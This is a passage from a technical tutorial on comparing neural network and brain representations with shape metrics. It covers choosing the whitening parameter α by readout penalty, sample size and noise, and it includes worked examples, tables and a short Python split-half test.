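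Many standard tools, including principal component analysis and most regression methods, need points in a Euclidean space, and a metric provides only distances. No arrangement of points can reproduce distances that violate the triangle inequality, and some distances that satisfy it can't be reproduced exactly either. Williams and colleagues therefore used multidimensional scaling, which looks for points whose distances approximate the given ones. With enough dimensions (about 20 gave good results), 95% of the pairwise distances were off by at most about 5% for the mouse regions and 10% for the image classifiers. Two dimensions distorted the distances badly. To plot the networks, they embedded them in 20 dimensions and used the top two principal components, which gave a noticeably different layout from embedding directly in two.

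Those distortion figures are for α = 1. A lower α changes the distances, so anyone who plans to run a regression on embedded networks should remeasure the distortion at the α they use.

Other analyses don't need the triangle inequality. These include reporting the distance between two networks, ranking models by their similarity to a brain region, and testing whether networks trained on the same task are closer than networks trained on different tasks. They only require each distance to be meaningful by itself, so held-out scores are acceptable even though they aren't a metric. A separate α for each pair is still a bad idea, because differences between the pairs' scores would then partly reflect their different α values.

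## Choosing α by what a readout could use

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a true metric, so we can't use the triangle inequality to choose between them. It is better to choose α based on what reads out the representation. In a network this is the next layer, in a brain it may be another region, and in a study it is often a linear probe, a small model trained to predict something from the activations. If the readout can use low-variance directions as easily as high-variance ones, α should be low so that the low-variance directions count in the comparison. Otherwise, α should be high.

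The simplest readout is linear. It gives each unit a weight and outputs the weighted sum Xw. Suppose we want its output to match one of the network's directions. In the reference network R, the first unit responds with 10·u1 and the second with u2. A weight of 0.1 on the first unit reproduces u1, and a weight of 1 on the second reproduces u2. A direction of size 0.01 would need a weight of 100. If large weights aren't penalized, the readout recovers all of these directions perfectly and their sizes don't matter, as CCA assumes.

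Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear readout, adds a penalty k on the squared weights. For a target along a direction of size s, it minimizes

(1 − sw)² + kw²

The best weight is w = s/(s² + k), and the output reaches only a fraction of the target:

s²/(s² + k)

With k = 1, the readout recovers 99% of u1, half of u2, and 0.01% of the direction of size 0.01.

Noise has the same effect as a penalty. If each unit carries independent noise with variance σ², a weight of 100 multiplies that noise by 100 along with the signal. Over m inputs, the noise adds mσ²w² to the expected squared error, so minimizing that error means minimizing the same expression with k = mσ².

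The ridge formula contains this same fraction. Squaring it gives

f(s)² = s²/((1 − α)s² + α) = (1/(1 − α)) · s²/(s² + k), where k = α/(1 − α)

The factor 1/(1 − α) cancels in the angle, so for any α below 1, the ridge formula gives each direction a squared size proportional to the fraction a penalized readout could recover. The mixed formula has no such interpretation, because it enlarges tiny directions as if the readout could amplify them without penalty. The rest of this section uses the ridge formula on matrices scaled to norm 1, except where it mentions raw units.

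### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, turned this idea into a general framework. They fit the best linear readout from each of two networks to the same target z, then measure how well the two outputs agree. Each readout maximizes

(1/m) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards an output that matches the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines what the weights cost. Most of their results use

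G = aC + bI

where C = XᵀX/m is the covariance matrix. The term with a penalizes the activity of the readout, which they compare to the energy a neuron spends on firing. The term with b penalizes the squared weights, like the cost of building and maintaining strong synapses.

The best output for a target z is K_X z, where K_X = (1/m) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ. If the target is random, with unit variance and no correlation between inputs, the average inner product of the two networks' outputs is the trace of K_X K_Y, and the average squared difference between them is ‖K_X − K_Y‖². Particular choices of G give several existing measures.

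| Measure | Penalty matrix G |
|---|---|
| CCA, as the mean squared canonical correlation | C |
| GULP | C + λI |
| Linear CKA | bI, for any b above 0 |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | (Tr C² / Tr C) I |

CCA and CKA divide the average inner product by the typical sizes of the two outputs. GULP, a distance described below, uses the average squared difference between the outputs. The last measure uses the inner product without dividing it, and gives 1.04 shared dimensions for R and A and 0.0002 for R and B.

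The ridge formula's own penalty, (1 − α)C + αI, belongs to this family too. It penalizes only activity at α = 0, only weights at α = 1, and a mix of the two in between. Harvey and colleagues point out that, with this penalty, the decoding score goes from CCA to linear CKA as α goes from 0 to 1. The shape metric ends at Procrustes instead because it sums the singular values of PᵀP′, the matrix of products between the partially whitened networks, while the decoding score sums their squares.

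For Procrustes distance, they prove a pair of bounds instead of an equality. Let θ be the angle between two partially whitened networks scaled to norm 1, and let D be the square root of the average squared difference between their readouts. In terms of the angle, the bounds are

2(1 − cos θ)/√r ≤ D ≤ 2 sin θ/√r

Here r is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and r is always at least 2.

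A small angle therefore guarantees that the readouts agree well on average. The converse only holds when r is small. Two networks at 90° have D = 1.41 if r = 2, but only 0.2 if r = 100. (Part of this drop is a matter of scale, because fixing the norm also shrinks the outputs of networks with many directions.)

In the running example, A and B tie as R's nearest neighbour at α = 0.0099, but D is 0.50 between R and A and 0.71 between R and B, so R's readouts agree better with A's than with B's. R differs from A in four small directions and from B in two large ones.

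These averages treat every pattern over the inputs as an equally likely target, which is a strong assumption because researchers care about some patterns more than others. If they have one target in mind, they can compare the two readouts' outputs for it directly, without choosing α. For example, if the target is u2, B's readout matches R's exactly at every penalty and A's readout outputs zero, even though A is closer to R at most values of α. Choosing α by readout makes sense when the tasks are unknown or too varied to list.

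### GULP and its penalty λ

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues defined a distance based on ridge readouts in *GULP* (2022). They centre each representation, scale it to a total variance of 1, and fit a readout to each with a penalty λ on the squared weights. The distance is the largest root-mean-square difference between the two readouts' predictions, over all targets up to a fixed size.

They compute ‖K_X − K_Y‖, which is an upper bound on that maximum because their proof maximizes separately for each input. The square of this norm sums all the squared eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y, whereas the worst case for a single target depends only on the largest of them. The norm equals the average-case distance of Harvey and colleagues.

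If the concern is the worst task that a reader might face, the GULP formula can rank networks in the wrong order. At λ = 0.001, the formula gives 1.81 for R and A and 1.41 for R and B, so B is closer to R. The worst single target gives 0.91 for R and A and 1.00 for R and B, so A is closer, and it stays closer at every λ above 0.

At λ = 0, GULP is a rescaled CCA distance based on squared correlations. At large λ it resembles CKA, except in its normalization. It is a pseudometric at every λ. Like the shape metrics on normalized data, it ignores every invertible linear map at λ = 0, and only rotations, reflections and overall scale above 0. One practical advantage of GULP over the angle is that it is an ordinary Euclidean distance between the matrices K_X and K_Y, so a set of networks can be laid out in Euclidean space without distortion, given enough dimensions.

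Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested whether GULP predicts how readouts behave. They measured the distances between 37 pretrained image classifiers on 10,000 images. They then fitted ridge readouts to random labels on 5,000 images and recorded how much the predictions of each pair of networks differed on 3,000 test images. At every penalty they tried, GULP with the same λ was the distance that best tracked these differences. The test favors GULP, though, because random labels match the formula's assumption about targets.

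A harder test was to predict a person's age from a photograph of their face. GULP with the matching λ still did far better than the older measures when the readout's penalty was 1 or 10⁻⁶. At penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², GULP with λ = 10⁻² did only about as well as CKA and Procrustes. When the linear readouts were replaced with logistic ones, which predict classes, GULP no longer predicted the differences. The evidence for choosing α by readout is therefore much stronger for linear regression than for classifiers.

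They also found a drawback of very small penalties. Among 400 networks they trained on handwritten digits, GULP at λ = 10⁻⁶ sorted the networks mostly by the rank of their representations, which is the number of independent directions a representation spans. At λ = 10⁻², networks of the same depth clustered together.

### Why λ doesn't convert exactly into α

For matrices of norm 1, setting α/(1 − α) = λ gives each direction the same weight in the shape metric as in GULP. For raw activations, the corresponding setting is k = mλ, because the ridge formula uses XᵀX where GULP uses XᵀX/m. The distances still differ, because only GULP squares the overlaps.

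In the running example, A and B are equally far from R at λ = 0.0041 under GULP and at λ = 0.010 (α = 0.0099) under the shape metric. Between these values of λ, A is closer to R under GULP and B is closer under the shape metric, even though both distances weight the directions identically.

The mismatch is larger in real networks. Among the 37 classifiers, *GULP* reports a nearly linear relationship between the GULP distance at intermediate λ and Procrustes distance on unwhitened data. Procrustes corresponds to α = 1, but the conversion gives an α below 0.5 for every λ below 1. This is probably because the GULP distance weights each side of a squared overlap by 1 when λ = 0 and in proportion to s² when λ is large. Somewhere in between, its weights come close to s, the weight Procrustes uses.

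So we can use λ to calculate how much of each direction a readout would recover, and give the shape metric the same weights. We shouldn't expect the resulting angles to reproduce GULP distances or the average disagreement between readouts.

### Do the small directions carry anything worth reading?

Even if a readout could use a small direction, that direction may carry no information. Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 against measures that, like CCA, are unchanged by any invertible linear map. One of their reasons, as DuPre and Poline summarize it, is that the success of style transfer suggests that distances between activations are meaningful. Style transfer uses a network's activations to repaint one image in the style of another. DuPre and Poline expect distances to be meaningful in brains too. This is a good argument for giving large directions more weight, but it doesn't show that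 small ones carry no information.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Chen and Bonner examined over 200,000 principal components from image networks that differed in initial weights, architecture or training task. They scored each component by how well the other networks' activations could predict it across 872 photographs. Most components scored near zero, so they were peculiar to one network. The shared components tended to have high variance and were also easier to predict from scans of human visual cortex. Across the three sets of trained networks, the correlation between a component's predictability from other networks and its predictability from brain scans ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after they controlled for each component's rank by variance. Variance therefore explains much of this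 correlation but not all of it, and some of the ten highest-variance components in a layer were barely shared.

They also cut each network down to its 5 or 10 most widely shared dimensions. Its similarity to visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), barely fell, and in trained networks it rose slightly. This is weaker evidence for a high α than it looks. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) found that a conventional RSA is sensitive to only a handful of dimensions, so removing the rest would hardly affect it. The low scores of individual components don't have this problem and are better evidence for a high α.

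Gauthaman and colleagues found much more agreement in small directions when they compared people with each other. They used 766 photographs that every participant had seen at least twice in the scanner. For each pair of people, they fitted the best rotation on some photographs and measured shared variance on the rest. The shared variance spanned slightly more than two orders of magnitude in rank, well past the hundredth dimension. When they aligned the brains by anatomy alone, they could detect only about ten shared dimensions. Shuffling the image labels removed the signal. The pattern also appeared in a second set of human scans and in recordings from monkeys.

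This is good evidence that small directions can be real and shared. The evidence applies to these directions as a group, because Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over bins of neighbouring ranks to detect the signal. They also found that the highest ranks were the least reliable, and that differences between individuals grew with rank. These findings come from comparing human brains, and may not hold between two networks or between a network and a brain.

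Counting directions this small requires a very low α. In one participant's scans, variance fell roughly as rank to the power −1.6. If that held exactly over 1,000 dimensions, the first ten would contain 83% of the variance and the hundredth would contain 0.03%. At α = 0.01, a readout would recover about half of the tenth dimension but only 3% of the hundredth. Lowering α to 0.0001 would raise recovery of the hundredth to 74%.

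Low-variance directions can also carry information that a network uses. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) review their 2024 experiments, which trained small networks to classify two features of the same input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The networks learned both perfectly, and the final layer read both with a linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the hard feature about 5%.

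If each feature lay along a single direction, a readout at α = 0.5 would recover 33% of the easy feature and 5% of the hard one. At α = 0.01 it would recover 98% and 83%. The features' sizes depended partly on which one the network learned first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between them. So a direction's size can reflect training history as well as importance.

The same experiments show how much a comparison can miss when large directions dominate. By RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other. Lowering α would help with the first problem by giving the hard feature more weight, but it might not make the networks trained only on the hard feature look more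 alike. Lampinen and colleagues explain that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. Two networks can therefore compute the same function along different directions, and this difference will add to the shape distance at every α.

If a study also records from the reader, researchers can check which directions the reader depends on. Wu and Pillow propose an index for this, based on a regression that predicts one brain region's activity from another's. The index is 1 if the regression weights favour the predicting region's largest principal components as much as possible, and 0 if they favour the smallest. They cite an argument from work on motor cortex that activity before a movement lies outside the dimensions that drive the muscles. In that case, a high α would emphasize activity that never reaches the muscles.

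The number of usable dimensions also depends on how the readout is fitted. In a recording of 111 neurons in one visual area and 37 in the next, Wu and Pillow's predictions stopped improving at 4 dimensions without a ridge penalty and at 7 with one. They caution that the correlations such a regression finds could come from a third region that drives both areas.

On this evidence, neither extreme of α is a safe default for every study. Low-variance directions in visual cortex deserve weight if the question is whether two people encode the same details. For a typical pair of image networks, most low-variance directions differ, so a low α gives a large distance. That distance matters if the intended readout could use the details in those directions.

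### From a stated readout to a range of α

The following rule uses the ridge formula and needs only a rough idea of the readout.

1. Express the readout's penalty as a fraction λ of the network's total variance. If the fitting procedure minimizes ‖z − Xw‖² + k‖w‖², then λ = k/‖X‖². If the limit is noise, λ is the noise variance of one unit divided by the signal variance of all units together. Give a low and a high estimate.
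2. Scale the centred activation matrices to norm 1 and convert both estimates with α = λ/(1 + λ).
3. Compute the distances at both ends of the range and at a few values in between. If the conclusion changes within the range, report that it depends on the readout.

If no penalty or noise level is available, λ can be chosen by deciding how much variance a direction should have to count half as much as it would under full whitening. A readout recovers half of a direction whose share of the total variance equals λ, so setting λ = 0.01 gives half weight to directions with 1% of the variance.

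For R, each small direction contains 1/102 of the variance, or about 0.98%. In these units, the penalty k = 1 from the start of this section, which recovered half of u2, is λ = 1/102. The table applies the rule to three readouts.

| Readout | λ | α | R to A | R to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a weak penalty | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 70.4° to 69.2° | 48.4° to 49.8° |
| Probe with a moderate penalty | 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.029 | 66.8° to 48.5° | 52.7° to 70.3° |
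| Reader of very noisy units | 0.1 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.5 | 33.3° to 15.8° | 80.5° to 87.8° |

For the weak penalty, B is closer to R throughout the range, and for the noisy units, A is closer throughout. For the moderate penalty, the order flips at α = 0.0099, so we can't tell which network is closer for that readout without a more precise estimate of λ.

All three ranges lie at or below α = 0.5. At α = 0.5 the penalty already equals the network's entire variance, and the readout can't recover more than half of any direction. Even α = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.11. It therefore makes more sense to space the values by a constant factor in λ than by equal steps in α.

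Scaling every matrix to norm 1 assumes that the penalty or noise grows with the network's overall activity. If the noise is instead fixed in the units of the activations, λ has to be calculated separately for each network, so each gets its own α. The triangle inequality still holds, but the distance now depends on overall scale. If the noise makes λ = 0.001 for R, a copy of R with activations ten times weaker has λ = 0.1, and the two are 29.5° apart. This distance reflects a real difference for a readout facing that noise, which can recover 91% of each small direction in R but only 9% in the weaker copy.

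## Choosing α by noise and sample size

Some directions that a readout could use are too small to measure well, because an activation matrix estimates a network's directions and their sizes from a limited number of inputs, units and trials. The estimates are worst for the smallest directions, which are the ones whitening enlarges. The data therefore set a lower limit on α, whatever the intended readout.

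### How similar unrelated networks look

When each network has m − 1 linearly independent units, enough to span every centred response to m inputs, the CCA distance is 0° regardless of what the networks compute.

This problem begins with fewer units than that. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space share at least a line. Similarly, two n-dimensional subspaces of an (m − 1)-dimensional space share at least 2n − (m − 1) dimensions. With 100 units in each network and 151 inputs, at least 50 of the 100 canonical correlations equal 1.

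With still more inputs, no correlation has to be 1, but chance keeps them all above zero. Suppose the two networks have n units each, with independent Gaussian responses. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly over the m − 1 dimensions, so its squared overlap with any fixed direction averages 1/(m − 1). There are n² such overlaps between the networks, and their sum equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Dividing by n gives a mean squared correlation of

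n/(m − 1)

The CCA angle uses the mean correlation, not the mean square, and random matrix theory gives that value too when n is large. For n = 100:

| Inputs m | Mean squared correlation | CCA angle between unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 0° |
| 151 | 0.67 | 41° |
| 201 | 0.50 | 50° |
| 401 | 0.25 | 64° |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 78° |
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 85° |

At 201 inputs, two unrelated networks look about as close as R and B, which share two of their three directions.

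When m is much larger than n, the mean correlation is about 0.85√(n/m), so bringing it below 0.1 takes about 72 inputs per unit. Few studies have that many. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses 25,000 samples for layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. When those samples were paired at random, a version of CKA that corrects for chance gave at most 0.00054. By the formula above, CCA would put unrelated 2,048-unit layers at about 76°, not 90°.

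### Why raising α lowers the chance level

Let P and P′ be two partly whitened matrices scaled to norm 1. If the rows of P′ are shuffled so that its responses no longer match the inputs, the squared entries of PᵀP′ add up to 1/(m − 1) on average. This holds at every α and under every formula because both matrices have norm 1.

The cosine is the nuclear norm of PᵀP′, which is the sum of its singular values. For a fixed sum of squares, the cosine is larger when more singular values share it. If one direction dominates both networks, there is essentially one singular value, and the cosine is typically about 1/√(m − 1), or 0.025 for 1,600 inputs. If 100 directions have equal size, the same sum of squares is spread over 100 singular values, and the cosine is about 0.21. So the chance level rises with the number of directions that are large after whitening, which is roughly what the participation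 ratio measures.

So α = 1 protects against chance similarity only if the raw variance is concentrated. In the netrep notebook mentioned earlier, Williams computes Procrustes distances between "networks" of random numbers in which all 64 units have equal variance. Based on the printed totals, the distances average 77.8° on the inputs used for fitting and 90.0° on new inputs. Scoring on held-out inputs removes the inflated similarity, but the scores are no longer a metric.

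The chance level can also create a false trend across models. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. The ratio of width to number of inputs ran from 0.19 to 8, so the widest models were far into the range where CCA gives 0° for any pair. Procrustes similarity correlated with the language models' capability at 0.89 before calibration against shuffled data and at 0.39 after. They followed earlier work in reporting the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models. The calibration corrects for this too, so width doesn't account for all of the drop.

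### The sampling experiment of 2021

Williams and colleagues examined how sample size affects the distance between two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They compared the networks at the last layer before average pooling and plotted distance against m/n for four metrics. The strictest metric only allowed units to be reordered. The other three allowed rotation, rotation after partial whitening (α = 0.5), and any invertible linear map (α = 0). Metrics that allowed more flexible alignments needed more inputs before the distance settled.

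Flattening had a similar effect. Under rotation alone, the distance between flattened layers was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole test set, while the distance between folded layers leveled off sooner. Flattened layers have more columns, which give the rotation many more ways to fit the data.

The α = 0.5 curve may understate how many inputs partial whitening needs, because the drift described earlier moves the metric towards Procrustes, which needs fewer. We can only infer that the drift affected this curve, because the netrep repository doesn't include the script for the figure. Repeating the experiment on matrices of norm 1 would show how much of the curve comes from the drift.

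### How far the bias can be corrected

The usual way to estimate a shape distance is to put the measured matrices straight into the formula. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analysed this "plug-in" estimate for Procrustes distance in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. The plug-in estimate of each squared norm is unbiased and converges quickly. The bias comes from the nuclear norm of the cross-covariance between the networks. With few inputs and many units, the best rotation partly fits chance patterns in the sample, which makes the estimated nuclear norm too large and the estimated distance too small.

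They proved an upper bound on the error in the squared distance per unit that shrinks roughly as n/√m. By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and so does keeping it constant when the number of units doubles. They also constructed a case in which the error is

(16B²/3π) √(n/m)

where B is the largest response of any unit. Doubling the units then requires only twice as many inputs, so the upper bound may be too pessimistic about width. Both results have the same dependence on m, which means that the rate 1/√m can't be improved in general.

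With B = 1, the constant 16/3π is twice the 0.85 in the chance correlation, because the worst case is a pair of unrelated networks and the squared distance contains twice the cosine. For two identical noiseless networks, the plug-in distance is zero at any sample size, so it has no bias. Too few inputs therefore compress a distance matrix by shrinking large distances while leaving small ones almost unchanged.

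The alternative estimator works with the squared singular values of the cross-covariance. The sums of these values, of their squares, of their cubes and so on have unbiased estimates. The nuclear norm is the sum of their square roots. The method approximates the square root with a polynomial, so it can estimate the norm as a weighted combination of the sums above. The user sets a limit on the bias, and an optimization chooses the weights that give the least variance within that limit. A tighter limit increases the variance. In simulations and on neural data, the estimator had much lower bias than the plug-in estimator, but its variance was higher, so it isn't always more accurate.

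The bias can't be removed altogether, because no unbiased estimator exists for the squared Procrustes distance or for CKA, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance*. Corrections can still help a great deal. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA greatly overstates the similarity of language models when there are many dimensions and few samples, and that debiased CKA largely fixes this. Debiased CKA generally keeps a little bias because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates.

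The measure that Xiong and colleagues study does have an unbiased estimator for its square. It is the distance between the two centred kernel matrices, without the division that turns their inner product into CKA. If ε = 1/m + 1/n + 1/n′, where n and n′ are the numbers of sampled units, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

(squared distance) × ε + ε²

This rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so natural images are no harder in that respect than simple stimuli. The paper doesn't argue that this distance is better than others in general. The distance weights large directions as heavily as linear CKA does, so it can't replace a low α for someone who wants small directions to count.

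Neither estimator covers partial whitening. When α < 1, the whitening matrix is estimated from the same inputs, which adds an error that these corrections do not remove.

### Too few units, and noise in training

Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect from using too few inputs. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, kept the stimuli fixed and varied the number of neurons. With fewer neurons, both CKA and CCA reported less similarity than the full populations had. (Their "CCA" is the mean squared correlation between the top ten components of each side.)

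This happens because the sampled directions turn away from the true ones. In a simple case, one direction has a large variance and the many others share a smaller one. If the large variance exceeds a threshold set by the ratio of stimuli to neurons, the sample contains a direction close to the true one. Below the threshold, the matching sample direction is a mixture of all the others and is almost unrelated to the true one. In neural data the variances decrease gradually, but the outcome is similar, and the sample recovers only the leading directions.

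Kang and colleagues can partly undo the loss by assuming the eigenvalues follow a power law and estimating the overlaps in the full population. On recordings from primate visual cortex, this method recovered similarity that had been missed because only a modest number of neurons were recorded. The method works only for the leading directions, since the sample contains too little information about the rest. A low α gives weight to those lost directions, and adding inputs without adding neurons doesn't recover them.

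A recording with few inputs and few neurons has two errors, one that raises the angular distance and one that lowers it. If they cancel, the distance may look plausible even though most of the low-variance directions are wrong.

Noise during training is different, because it changes the networks and not just the measurement. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy data sets drawn from the same source. For networks with two linear layers, they derived the correlation between the learned representations. If r is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR is the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise, the correlation for r above 1 is

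SNR / (SNR + 1/(r − 1))

At SNR = 1, this gives 0.91 for r = 11, 0.5 for r = 2 and 0.09 for r = 1.1. Below r = 1 a different formula applies. As r decreases, the correlation rises again and then falls; it is 0.17 at r = 0.5. The dip is near r = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly. Nonlinear networks and real classification tasks showed the same dip.

Their alignment measure uses the ranks of neighbours, so its values don't carry over to shape distances, but the distinction between error from limited inputs and differences from training still applies. Using more comparison inputs gives a more precise estimate of a training difference but doesn't make the difference smaller. To find out whether a distance between two architectures exceeds what training noise produces, one has to retrain each architecture on fresh data and measure the distance between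 the copies.

### A test for each value of α

A metric should place a network closer to itself than to a scrambled copy of itself. If it can't do this at some α, it isn't very useful for comparing different networks at that α. The following test checks this for responses that vary from trial to trial.

1. Split the trials for each input at random into two halves and average each half. This gives two activation matrices, X₁ and X₂, for the same network and the same inputs.
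2. Normalize both matrices and compute the angle between them at each α. Repeat with several random splits.
3. Shuffle the rows of X₂ and recompute the angle, about 200 times for each α.
4. Discard every α at which the split-half angles overlap the shuffled ones for any network in the study.

With the functions `prepare` and `angle` from the earlier code, one split takes a few lines:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

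def self_check(X1, X2, f, shuffles=200):
    P1, P2 = prepare(X1, f), prepare(X2, f)
    null = [angle(P1, P2[rng.permutation(len(P2))])
            for _ in range(shuffles)]
    return angle(P1, P2), np.quantile(null, 0.05)
```

An α fails unless the first number is below the second. Shuffling rows doesn't change a matrix's covariance, so the code whitens each half only once.

Suppose that the 97 extra directions of size 0.01 in network R are noise, so that each half of the trials has the same three main directions but a different random tail. With 1,600 inputs and activations in raw units, the angles are approximately as follows:

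| Method | R to itself, split-half | R to itself, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (α = 0) | 76.5° | 77.7° |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 48.9° | 83° |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 19.8° | 87° |
| Ridge, α = 0.5 | 5.0° | 88° |
| Procrustes (α = 1) | 0.7° | 89° |

(The earlier comparison gave 88.3° for CCA because the tails there were exactly orthogonal. Random tails overlap by chance.)

Under CCA (α = 0), R is only 1° closer to itself than to a scrambled copy. The shuffled angles vary by only a fraction of a degree at this size, so α = 0 would still pass a significance test. But such a small gap leaves little room for finer distinctions, so its size matters as well as the overlap. The mixed formula at α = 0.5 passes by a wider margin but still puts R almost 50° from itself, because it amplifies directions with very little variance.

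Each half is noisier than the full data because it has only half the trials, which makes the test somewhat strict. Comparisons between networks should use halves too. The angle between X₁ and Y₂ is evidence of a difference only if it is larger than both the angle between X₁ and X₂ and the angle between Y₁ and Y₂. When two regions are recorded simultaneously, comparing opposite halves also prevents the noise they share on each trial from counting as similarity.

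Most artificial networks give the same response every time, so their trial halves would be identical. For these networks, the uncertainty is in the whitening. To measure it, one can compute a whitening matrix from each of two sets of inputs, apply both to a third set, and measure the angle between the results. At α = 1 there is no whitening, so the angle is always 0° and doesn't test the rotation. To test the rotation, one can compute the distance between two networks with half the inputs and again with all of them. If the distance is larger with all of them, chance is still inflating the similarity.

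Checking that two halves of the inputs give the same distance between networks isn't enough, because both halves have the same bias. For example, CCA gives 0° in both halves when there are more independent units than inputs.

Gröger and colleagues also use the shuffles to correct the score. They take the similarity τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescale an observed similarity c to (c − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if c is below τ. This works well for testing whether similarity exceeds chance. It is less suitable for a distance matrix, because τ differs from pair to pair and the triangle inequality may fail. Xiong and colleagues also object that a zero point found by resampling doesn't account for the bias from sampling only some of the inputs or units. It seems safer to use the shuffles only to rule out values of α, without rescaling the distances.

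### When the inputs are not independent

Shuffling assumes that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that any order would have been equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Gröger and colleagues note that when samples are grouped or clustered, the shuffles need to be restricted to keep that structure.

The mouse recordings in the 2021 paper, for example, cover 1,600 movie frames, but Williams and colleagues smoothed the spike counts with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 20 frames. Even if the unsmoothed responses were independent from frame to frame, two unrelated smoothed traces would have a mean squared correlation of about 1/32, compared with 1/1,599 for 1,600 independent frames. In this respect the recording is equivalent to about 32 independent inputs, fewer than the 100 components Williams and colleagues kept per region.

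Shuffling individual frames would destroy the smoothness and give a baseline much too close to 90°. It is better to shift one recording in time by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start, because this preserves the smoothness of each trace. The shift must be much longer than the filter, here at least 100 frames. In the code, `np.roll(P2, shift, axis=0)` replaces the permutation. The published analysis used α = 1, where a few large directions probably limit the problem. At α = 0, whitening would restore the fast fluctuations that the filter had almost removed, and regions could look alike only because they all went through the same filter.

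### Estimating α from one network's covariance

Statisticians often deal with a poorly estimated covariance by shrinking it towards a multiple of the identity:

(1 − γ)XᵀX + γvI

Here v is the mean of s² over the n directions, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Large eigenvalues decrease and small ones increase, which counters the tendency of eigenvalues estimated from small samples to be too spread out.

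The ridge formula whitens with (1 − α)XᵀX + αI, which has the same form. If we scale the network to unit mean variance per direction, v is 1 and α equals γ. If we scale it to norm 1, v is 1/n, and α/(1 − α) equals γ/(1 − γ) divided by n.

In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a way to choose γ from the data of a single network. It divides the estimated sampling error of the covariance by the squared distance between the covariance and its target, vI. For Gaussian responses, this comes to roughly

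γ = (1 + PR) / (m(1 − PR/n))

with a maximum of 1, where PR is the participation ratio of the network before whitening. Since each network's α depends on that network alone, the distances still form a metric.

For R, with PR = 1.04 and n = 3, γ is 0.031 at 100 inputs. On the norm-1 scale that is α = 0.0106, just above the tie at 0.0099, so A is closer to R. With 1,600 inputs, α falls to 0.00065 and B is closer, even though the networks haven't changed. As the number of inputs m grows, the shrinkage estimate of α goes to zero and the metric approaches CCA, because shrinkage reflects only how well we know the covariance, not whether small directions should count. It makes more sense to use the estimate as a lower limit on α and choose how far above it to go based on the readout.

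An α from Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage formula can be too low even as a lower limit. For R with the 97 noise directions and 1,600 inputs, γ is 0.0013, and the split-half angle falls only from 76.5° to 63°. The formula minimizes the error in the covariance, where directions of size 0.01 hardly matter, but whitening uses the inverse square root, where they matter most. The formula also treats trial noise as real variance. With enough inputs, it can estimate the noise covariance very accurately, so it applies very little shrinkage. An α from shrinkage therefore has to pass the split-half test like any other.

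## Tuning α on data, or reporting a sweep

The intended readout and the quality of the data usually narrow α to a range, not a single value. Researchers can then tune α within that range, using held-out inputs or networks already known to differ, or they can report distances across the whole range. Tuning makes sense for predicting one system's responses from another's. For measuring a distance, a sweep is usually better, because a single tuned α can hide that the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

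### Tuning on held-out data

Brain-imaging researchers have a practical reason to tune α, because they want a classifier trained on some people's scans to work on other people's. Xu and colleagues found that regularizing between CCA and Procrustes improved this kind of classification.

In one such test, Lorbert and Ramadge aligned brain scans from ten people using 400 time points from *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, which all ten had watched in the scanner. They trained classifiers on scans of people viewing images from seven classes, such as faces, houses and shoes, and tested them on other people's scans. In ventral temporal cortex, accuracy was 35.7% with anatomical alignment and 48.6% with hyperalignment (α = 1). Chance was 14.3%, and classifiers trained on a person's own scans reached 42.7%. To tune α, one repeats the alignment and classification at each value and keeps the value with the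 highest accuracy.

Tuning α only works if α makes a measurable difference. Over the whole cortex, hyperalignment raised accuracy from 34.6% to 36.3%, which is nine more correct answers out of 560. When alignment itself adds so little, the differences between values of α are probably too small to show which is best.

Tuning doesn't require labels. Bilenko and Gallant's (2016) Python package, Pyrcca, tunes regularized CCA by prediction. It holds out a random 20% of the inputs, fits the model to the rest at each penalty, and predicts each data set's held-out responses from the other data sets. It does this ten times and keeps the penalty and number of components whose predictions correlate best with the real responses. The default grid has ten penalties from 0.001 to 10, spaced by a constant factor. By default, the score averages only the best-predicted fifth of the correlations, which limits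 the influence of noisy measurements but favors penalties that suit whatever the data sets share most clearly.

A penalty from this package doesn't convert directly into α. By default, the package works from the kernel matrix K = XXᵀ and adds the penalty λ to K². The eigenvalues of K are s², so a direction of size s ends up with size

s² / √(s⁴ + λ)

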